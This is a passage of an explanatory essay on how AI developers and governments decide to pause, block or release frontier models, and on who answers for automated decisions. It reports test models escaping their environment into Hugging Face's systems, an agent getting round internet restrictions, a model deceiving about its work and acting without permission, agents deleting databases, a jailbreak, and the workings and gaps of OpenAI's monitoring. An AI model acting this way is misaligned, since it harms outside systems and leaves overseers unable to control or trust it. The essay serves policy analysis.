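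| Overall | 18% | 54% |

No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so a decision engine could not compare test results with them.

The commitments to halt development were also weak. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause, so they could keep their commitments without ever pausing. It wasn't clear who had the final say or a veto.

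The percentages deserve some caution. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper by Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote this study, so the scores measure how closely the companies' documents match one group's ideal. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, that they assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that a company may not act as its documents suggest. The finding about pauses depends less on the scoring, because anyone can read the wording.

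Vague wording may also protect companies legally. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promises to stop at a stated test score risks a fine if it continues, but it runs little risk if it promised only to "consider" stopping. The maximum fine per violation is only 1% of the $100 million that a training run at California's threshold cost in 2023.

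### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their closed environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Over the following months, unusually detailed information emerged about how a large developer decides to stop something.

| When | What software did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the incident | OpenAI describes no automatic stop | to halt risky research runs and review them one by one |
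| 7 August | ran tests in which an unreleased model, Astra, did strikingly well | that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity |
| By 18 August | OpenAI describes no automatic trigger | to pause some training for two weeks and postpone the largest run |
| Under the new monitoring | detects and investigates suspicious activity, then alerts staff | whether to clear the alarm or pause the activity |
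| September | ran alignment tests on GPT-6.1 Astra | not to release it |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the summer's decisions. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload to determine which could safely resume.

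The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It gives the incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra as its reasons for slowing down, but names no threshold that started the pause or set its length.

OpenAI's 2024 framework barred further development of any model that still counted as critical after safeguards. By 2026, OpenAI was using a later version, which it was already rewriting, and the ban had become a list of conditions for continuing. Under the 2024 rule, the project would have stopped when OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical. Instead, OpenAI required its strictest security for the model and kept many workloads paused until they met the new standard, while the rest continued. It released Astra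 in September.

### The alarm that ends with a person

OpenAI automated how it detects problems far more than how it responds to them. Its monitoring starts with classifiers, small detection programs that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. Each further stage uses more computing power, so the most thorough investigators run only on cases that earlier stages flagged.

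OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have another 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run "stops" if staff can't clear the alarm in time. OpenAI's wording is weaker because it requires someone to stop the run. The rule is fail-closed as written, but a tired engineer could still let a run continue because colleagues have spent weeks preparing it. Even if everyone meets the time limits, about an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. An agent that acts every two seconds would take 1,800 actions in that time.

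OpenAI could automate the last step by having software pause any run that nobody has cleared within 30 minutes. A false alarm would waste computing time, but staff could normally resume the run from a saved copy. A missed violation could damage systems outside the company, so the automatic pause seems the better default. OpenAI doesn't explain why it leaves the step to people.

The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The Next Web notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total computing this is, so readers can't work out the full amount from the 20%.

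OpenAI also did not publish how many violations the system misses or how many of its alarms are false. Part of the system relies on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said does not always accurately reflect a model's motives.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. About a week later, it cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. It was more often deceptive about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes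 used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

People decided that the test evidence was bad enough to act on. Neither problem belongs to the three capability categories that the Safety Advisory Group had assessed for o3. Under a rule based only on whether a model could hack, help build weapons or improve itself, GPT-6.1 Astra could have been released if it was no more capable than the version already on sale.

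The decision is weaker evidence that judgement withstands commercial pressure, because commercial interest and safety both favoured cancellation. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell, and the company planned to train the same underlying model further. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. A harder test would be a model that customers badly want and that fails only on safety.

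OpenAI has since said it hopes to work towards justifying future training runs with "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. Its guidelines call for written dissents, the ability to pause or roll back a run, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz would also require approval from the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to veto doesn't rest with one level of management. He also thinks an attempted violation should count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which would give the process more early warnings.

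### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic had gone further than most of its competitors by promising to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for such a condition is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended a similar position that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if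 it came to believe otherwise.

That last promise is still an if-then commitment, but the company's own belief triggers it. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the position more fundamentally in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

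Two months before Anthropic's change, Stelling and colleagues warned that companies that measure risk relative to their rivals could weaken their standards together. Competition is strongest when the two leading companies are close. Neither then has a significant lead, so under a condition that requires one, neither has to pause, even if both have inadequate safeguards.

In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks although it had close rivals. This shows that a company can stop briefly on its own, but the pause was too short to show what OpenAI would do if its safeguards needed a year of work. Anthropic argued at the time that it didn't need to slow down because its safeguards were solid, and pointed to a 186-page risk report.

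### A fixed wait or a safety test

Anthropic took a different step in November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the delay could grow. Amodei also proposes a law requiring a longer wait. As Lifland quotes him, the wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days for a model with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

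The wait is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people intervening or understanding what happens. The wait starts when a new model exists, whether or not anyone has found a problem with it.

A time limit is much easier to automate than a judgement about risk. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes that developers send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each saved version of a model. The company could use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days after the filing. An enforcement point would only have to match the fingerprint and compare two dates. The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to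 find.

Someone still has to judge which models the wait applies to. Suppose a law covers models at least ten points better on some index, and a company improves its model by four points at a time. If the law compares each version with the one before, no version has to wait. In annawang's design, the law compares each version with the last model that completed its wait, so the third update, 12 points ahead, would have to wait. A developer that wrongly claimed a model wasn't covered would face a penalty.

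The design lets the company continue training while the clock runs. According to annawang, blocking training as well would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Someone must also define where testing a model ends and learning from it begins, since a model being tested might suggest a better way to train the next one.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time these waits would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), or AI far beyond human ability.

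| Length of wait | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (60 to 90 days) | about 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delay can be longer than one wait because each new model has to wait in turn. It remains modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks without stopping its research, and Lifland estimates that this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

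These estimates rest on the same group's model, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland calls his figures highly uncertain. He also assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, an assumption he considers generous. The estimates support the fairly narrow conclusion that a wait gives testers some time but is unlikely to gain the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

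A fixed wait also doesn't depend on what the testers find. If they discover serious deception on day 13, the rule alone lets the company use the model the next day, and if they have all the evidence they need on day 3, the company still has to wait. Discussing OpenAI's pause in August, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that slowing down should mean giving a laboratory enough time to meet a safety standard, not imposing a fixed delay.

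According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei has also suggested checkpoints where a model that reached a defined level of capability could advance only with evidence of specific safety properties. OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold's criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

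OpenAI regards perplexity as the most promising basis for these thresholds, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Measuring it takes little compute, and a company can't easily raise its model's perplexity on purpose without making the model worse. But companies' figures would be comparable only if they used the same texts and divided them into tokens the same way. A model may also become much better at using tools while its prediction of ordinary text hardly changes.

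Lifland doubts that evidence triggers can work yet. He argues that the science of assessing AI risk is so immature that decisions to block a model will involve contested judgement. He would rather cap how much computing power companies use for AI research, because that is easier to measure.

A law could combine the two triggers by requiring both a minimum wait and a passed safety test. The wait would keep a company from rushing the test, and a model that failed would stay out of use even after the wait ended. Defining a valid test would still be difficult, but the wait would guarantee some time to look for problems the test doesn't cover.

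### Laws that wait for automation

O'Keefe and Frazier propose writing "automatability triggers" into the law itself, so that a legislature could pass an AI regulation that takes effect only once automation has brought the cost of compliance below a set level. They say they are on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, and they offer the triggers as a way to soften it.

O'Keefe and Frazier start from the cost of compliance. California estimated that companies would initially spend about $55 billion to comply with its 2018 privacy law, and large firms can bear such costs more easily than start-ups. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future AI agents to do much of the compliance work cheaply. The agents could attack a model to find its weaknesses, run evaluations, watch for incidents, write reports and correspond with regulators. A legislature worried about acting too early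 could therefore pass a law now and have its duties begin once compliance is affordable.

Somebody would have to certify that the trigger had been met. Developers know their own costs best, but they gain from delay if they dislike the law. Companies that sell compliance software gain from an early date, and O'Keefe and Frazier advise scepticism about such companies' claims. A regulator has less commercial interest but may lack the expertise, and the politicians it answers to may want a particular answer. An independent body could run a public trial in which several tools check the same set of AI systems, including some in which the body has planted violations.

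The result of such a trial would depend on which work it counts. Governance-as-Code reduced the audit of the credit chatbot from 72 hours of work to 18. That would trigger a law that took effect once an audit required less than 20 hours, but it might not if the certifier also counted the time spent writing the 43 checks. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures, so the result would fall far short of a trigger that required almost no human work.

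Interested parties could try to influence the figure. A developer that wants to postpone the law might keep its records in a form that software can't read, or assign more lawyers than the work needs. A vendor might offer a tool that is cheap because it finds little. The trial therefore needs to set a minimum share of planted violations that a tool must catch, as well as a limit on cost. It should also measure the cost at a company with well-kept records, so that nobody can delay the law through bad bookkeeping. The largest AI developers may also build the tools that determine when the law applies to them, which gives them another way to influence the result.

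The trigger might also never fire. O'Keefe and Frazier limit their prediction to tasks that an agent can do on a computer, which excludes guarding a data center. If a law contains 20 duties and takes effect only when software can perform all of them cheaply, a single duty that needs people could keep the other 19 from ever taking effect. Legislators could avoid this by giving each duty its own trigger and a final date on which it begins regardless of cost. A company could still delay a duty by manipulating the test, but only until that date.

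A late trigger may be worse than none for the most serious risks. An AI system that can reliably search another frontier model for dangerous abilities, secure it against attack and explain its behavior is probably very capable, so by the time such systems make compliance cheap, the first model that could help a novice build a weapon may already exist. A duty to file standard reports can reasonably wait until software can write them, but a duty intended to catch that first dangerous model must take effect earlier, even if compliance is expensive.

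### Binding rules and human judgement

A binding trigger lets everyone know in advance what a company will do. It also makes a breach easier to prove, and if it applies to the whole industry, no company falls behind its competitors by obeying it. OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and says that its pause in September hurt its competitive position. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom doubted in August how long such restraint would last, since it depended on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment.

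But a company's own rule binds it only until the company changes the rule, as Anthropic did when it removed its pledge. An engine enforcing the pledge would have made little difference, since Anthropic could have edited the rule there too. Writing a trigger into law prevents this, but the law may be hard to correct when a test turns out to be faulty. If a statute had set a limit on SWE-Bench Pro scores, developers would have remained bound by that faulty benchmark until the legislature amended it.

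Judgement is better than a capability threshold for handling surprises. In September, OpenAI's staff could weigh deception and unauthorized actions that a threshold might not have covered. But decision-makers can also find reasons to continue, especially when a release is late and a competitor has just announced a better model. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a decision to proceed was made carefully or because it was convenient.

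The two kinds of error are a reason to give people more power to stop a model than to release it. A failed test or an uncleared alarm would halt the run automatically, and staff could also halt a run when the model had passed every test. No one who profits from the release, such as a manager, could overrule a failed test on their own. These rules would have allowed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

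Such a system would cause more false blocks, so it needs a way to correct them. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions, and developers could appeal through the same procedure. In urgent cases, annawang would let the auditor release one named version of a model early for a single purpose, such as countering a model that is already causing damage. The legislature or standards body would then have to confirm or revoke that exception within a set number of days.

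## Who answers for a wrong decision

An appeal can correct a wrong verdict only if somebody can work out how the engine reached it and has the authority to change it. Both are difficult because several people share each verdict: the rule writer, the tester, the engine's supplier, its operator and the manager who approves the result. Even when all five do their jobs properly, their combined work can produce a wrong decision.

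### The index that passed

Suppose the credit chatbot's new index passes its test because 24 of 500 answers (4.8%) contain invented claims and the limit is 5%. In real use, 9% of answers contain them, because most of the test questions were about savings accounts and many customers ask about refinancing. One customer takes out an expensive loan after the chatbot falsely tells her she has the right to repay it early without a fee, and she wants to know who is responsible.

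The test didn't resemble real customer traffic, and nobody had the job of checking whether it did. Everyone involved can truthfully defend their own part. The person who wrote the rule chose the limit and assumed that the test would resemble real traffic. The tester counted correctly, using the questions the company had supplied. The supplier's software correctly found 4.8% to be less than 5%, and the operator ran every required step. The manager signed because the index had passed, and the company had bought the engine so that managers wouldn't have to repeat the tests.

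*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a similar gap in fraud detection. A learned model gives a payment a risk score of 0.72. Only payments scoring 0.75 or higher go to a reviewer, so this one goes through. If it later proves fraudulent, the model may have scored it wrongly, or the threshold may have been wrong for that kind of payment. Data scientists own the model, business or compliance staff own the threshold, and perhaps neither group fully understands how the two interact.

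Flannery and colleagues demand that each policy have one owner. The chatbot's 5% limit would then have an owner, but nobody would be responsible for whether the test matches the limit. A company could fix this by naming one person who answers for the whole verdict, including whether the evidence suits the rule. That person needs the power to reject a test and delay a release. Otherwise they become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled.

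The borrower may not have to sort out these roles herself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees. One small claim doesn't settle the law elsewhere, but it suggests that the company dealing with the customer pays first and then tries to recover the money from its supplier.

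### The account that closed

A false block can have just as many contributors. Suppose the bank's payments engine holds any payment with a risk score of 0.70 or more. A customer who has just moved house and bought a new phone tries to pay her rent. The payment scores 0.74, so the engine holds it. The operator, a fraud officer with 200 cases to clear that day, glances at the score and closes the customer's account.

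The person who wrote the rule chose 0.70 for a temporary hold and did not intend it to justify a closure. The tester measured how much fraud the score catches, but not how many honest customers it stops. The supplier provides the score and leaves the decision to the bank. The manager approved the procedure because a person reviews every case, although Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed how little such a review can achieve. The officer made the final decision based only on the score.

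The customer whose rent payment was wrongly blocked will complain, but a false pass may never be noticed. Solozobov points out that false blocks usually produce reviews, appeals and case files, while a fraudulent payment that went through looks like any other payment. He makes an exception for people who have no usable appeal, such as those who lose benefits through an automated welfare system. A manager who judges an engine by complaints will therefore hear mostly about false blocks, and may loosen a threshold that was already too lax. Checking a random sample of the passes would help correct this.

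### What a record must hold

To reconstruct the decision on the chatbot's index, an investigator needs at least five things.

| Field | Example | What it lets an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule version | limit of 5%, version 7, written by the risk committee | which limit applied that day, and who chose it |
| Evidence | 24 of 500 answers, with the details of the test | what information the engine used |
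| Verdict | pass, 14 May, 10:32 | what the engine decided, and when |
| Override | none | whether anyone changed the verdict, and why |
| Authority | head of lending, under the release policy | who could have stopped the release |

The last field is the easiest to forget because software can log the first three automatically. A record of an override is also of little use if it omits the reason, because a later reader can't tell whether the override was a considered exception or a favor.

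A system's design affects how much of this it records without extra effort. Solozobov compared four kinds of system on six properties of a decision record: the decision's context, its logic, the boundary between one outcome and another, signs of its quality, any override or escalation, and its timing. He judged whether each kind of system would supply each property "by construction", with no additional logging. The last column includes half credit for properties that extra tools could recover.

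| Kind of system | Share supplied by construction | With half credit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Learned model combined with rules | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Learned model with a human reviewer | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Several agents that delegate to one another | 0.00 | 0.17 |

A rule's decision is easier to trace than a human reviewer's. When a rule escalates a case, the software can store which threshold the case crossed. A reviewer uses discretion, so the record may not show the reason for an override.

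The figures are Solozobov's own ratings of 24 combinations, based on how each kind of system works rather than on measurements of real systems. Part of the result follows from the definitions, because in a system of fixed rules the rules are the logic. A carefully logged group of agents could easily have better records than a neglected rules engine. The zero applies only to systems in which agents built on language models split up a task and hand parts of it to others, not to a single agent with a fixed set of tools.

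The comparison suggests that a decision engine should use ordinary rules to reach its final verdict, as Canale also proposed. People may not be able to establish why an agent tried to delete a folder, but the engine can still record which rule allowed the deletion and on what evidence.

A company that keeps logs may still be unable to answer an auditor's questions. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the assumption that logs are enough the "container fallacy". For example, a firewall's log may show that it permitted a request, but not what the request then did to the database behind the firewall. The two events are so closely related that people easily assume the log covers both.

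The model therefore starts from one question about one decision and checks whether the stored evidence can answer it. It looks at eight properties:

- who acted
- on whose authority
- what the action was allowed to affect
- which policy applied
- what the decision rested on
- which data and resources the action touched
- at what point in the system's life it happened
- how strongly someone can verify the evidence

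A company then receives one of five grades, from improvised record-keeping to continuous checks that the evidence is sufficient.

Three public incidents show why a record of authorization is needed. In July 2025 an AI agent at Replit, a coding platform, deleted a database. The coding tools Cursor and Claude Code took similar destructive actions in August 2025 and February 2026, respectively. The destruction is documented in all three cases, but Solozobov found no single record showing under which rules anyone had authorized it.

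He ran his open-source software on these incidents and on 140 synthetic scenarios, and its reconstructions were between 53.6% and 100% complete. He says these results describe how his implementation behaves and are not external validation. The software also merges the first two properties, an agent's identity and the authority behind it, which investigators need to separate. The exercise shows that the procedure runs, but not that auditors who use it reach better conclusions. A company can still borrow the basic idea with little effort by picking an old verdict at random, giving an outsider the stored record, and seeing whether they can explain the verdict.

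### A complete record of a wrong decision

A record with every field filled in may still describe a bad decision. In another of Solozobov's examples, a payment would score 0.85 with correct data and go to a reviewer. But the customer's recent activity is missing because of a delay, so the payment scores 0.62 and passes. The record accurately stores the data that the model received, the score, the threshold and the verdict, and it looks exactly like the record of a harmless payment.

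To find the missing information, an investigator would have to look outside the record, either by learning how the payment turned out, which may take months, or by comparing the stored data with the original source. Automatic monitoring catches some of these faults because they shift the overall pattern of scores, but it can miss errors that don't.

A decision can also be wrong when the data are correct. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a university that uses test scores to predict how well applicants will do. The scores may predict results quite accurately, partly because good schools raise both scores and results. Suppose the university rejects a student from a poorly funded school because it takes her low score as a sign that she lacks the capacity to learn. Even if the university could use a log to confirm the score, the cut-off and the accuracy of the forecast, she would still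 have a good case against the rejection.

She should therefore be able to challenge the reasoning as well as the data when she appeals. Mukundan and colleagues argue that a person shouldn't have to prove some hidden "true" trait to win a review. The university would have to justify treating the score as a measure of potential, which is fairer because the university chose the test and holds the evidence about it.

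### What European law requires

The EU AI Act covers part of the record and part of the review. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the systems operate. For most systems, it doesn't specify which fields the logs must contain. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. The chatbot's borrower may not discover the repayment fee for years, and by then a company that kept the logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them.

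Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust a machine too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. The hurried fraud officer could cite them to argue for more time and information. Neither Article 12 nor Article 14 determines who pays for a wrong decision.

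The Act's duties apply to the AI system being judged and may not cover the engine that judges it. According to one of the Act's recitals, the definition of an AI system shouldn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Logging could therefore be required for a learned credit model but not for the fixed-rule gate that released it.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

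The EU's Court of Justice extended this protection in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a credit score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA wouldn't disclose how it had weighted her data, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the duty to explain would fall only on the lender, which wouldn't have the information the agency held.

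Under the ruling, if the bank in the closed-account example closes accounts mainly because of the supplier's score, the supplier may be making a decision under Article 22, even though it doesn't close the accounts itself. The officer's glance probably wouldn't change that, because guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the result and who considers all the relevant data. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

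Article 22 doesn't cover decisions about a model, so the chatbot's owner has no GDPR right to human review if a gate wrongly blocks a new index. The borrower has no such right over the false pass either, because the chatbot advised her and she decided for herself. For products sold from 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability directive will treat software as a product, but it compensates injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses. The borrower's claim would probably depend on national contract, consumer or negligence law. The woman whose account the bank closed has a clearer route, although a badly chosen test or threshold harmed them both.

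### Michigan and Australia

Two public scandals show what happens when an automatic rule is wrong and the appeal doesn't work. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system for processing claims and detecting fraud. It compared what claimants and employers had reported, and sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, so people seemed to have earned money while claiming benefits. It then sent them questions, often through an online account they no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

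The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015.

| How the finding arose | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 wrong findings, or 70%. The more often cited figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automatic findings. People may have prevented some mistakes, though they may also have handled different cases. They still got almost half of their cases wrong. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed the victims to seek damages from the state, which settled for $20 million.

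Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, ran from 2015 to 2019 and estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual income. A person might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lose her job and correctly report no income for the other 13. Dividing her annual income of A$26,000 by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The government expected people in her position to disprove this, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

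The federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, but the proposal that went to the cabinet claimed that no new law was necessary. Tribunal members later ruled against averaging in individual cases. The department didn't appeal, but it kept using averaging. Because the rulings weren't public, other people with similar debts didn't know about them.

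Both schemes would have done well in Solozobov's comparison, because they applied fixed rules and every verdict could have been reproduced exactly from a log. But applying the rules consistently only meant making the same mistake with everyone.

Designers of decision engines for AI can learn from how missing evidence was handled. Treating silence as fraud is a kind of fail-closed rule, and it is a harmful default when it takes away someone's income. The Australian tribunals also show that an appeal has to be able to change the rule. If an engine stores the rule version with each verdict, reviewers can use one successful appeal against a rule to reopen every other verdict that relied on it.

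Other features of the two scandals don't apply to decisions about AI models. Their victims were mostly people with little money who faced the power of a state, whereas the developer of a blocked model usually has lawyers and can publicize its case. Both schemes could have failed without machine learning, so opaque models weren't the cause. The correct answers could be found in payslips and employers' records, but no such records exist for a frontier model's future dangers, so an appeal body would have to judge a forecast.

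### The suspension of Fable 5

The United States faced that problem in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its most capable models. Fable 5 wouldn't answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. The more powerful model underneath, Mythos 5, didn't have the safeguards added for public use.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company was ordered at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, an industry website, Anthropic explained that it couldn't tell foreign users from American ones in real time.

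The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", but it had received only verbal evidence. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. By Anthropic's account, this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, and outsiders couldn't check its claims because the government didn't publish its evidence.

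The evidence is known from press reports. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive alerted officials after an Amazon researcher found the flaw. It also relays a *Politico* report that officials told Anthropic the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified the jailbreak. Verifying that a jailbreak works doesn't establish how much harm it makes possible, which was the point in dispute.

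The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company needs a license for certain exports. According to Lawfare, such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new rule normally requires, and the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the legal powers cited in the letter authorize the order. One provision covers military intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreign nationals. It is also unclear whether answering a question "exports" a model, since the user never receives its weights or code. The public could examine these points only because Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. A lawsuit followed a week later.

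The Commerce Department let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither side described the technical changes behind the reversal.

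Of the five fields in a decision record, the public knew the verdict and, after the leak, the claimed authority. It never saw a rule, and it had the evidence only second-hand. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a letter from Congress reportedly asked for much the same information: the legal basis, the technical evaluations, the review process and the conditions for restoring access.

### Executive Order 14409

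Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an order on testing frontier models. The suspension didn't rely on that order, but the order set up the process meant to handle such questions.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs several agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities within 60 days. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft provided for 90 days.

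The arrangement is voluntary, and the section that creates it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The order contains no procedure for appealing a designation and creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. A developer can stay out of the scheme, which in theory makes the lack of an appeal less serious, but in practice refusing may harm the developer. A company that complies with a government request also has no formal order to challenge. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

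Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts one reason for secrecy, that a public benchmark would help adversaries learn which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives Congress's audit office no role. Researchers and smaller companies can't find out where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Two days after the 60-day period ended on 1 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

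### Whether a published rule would have been better

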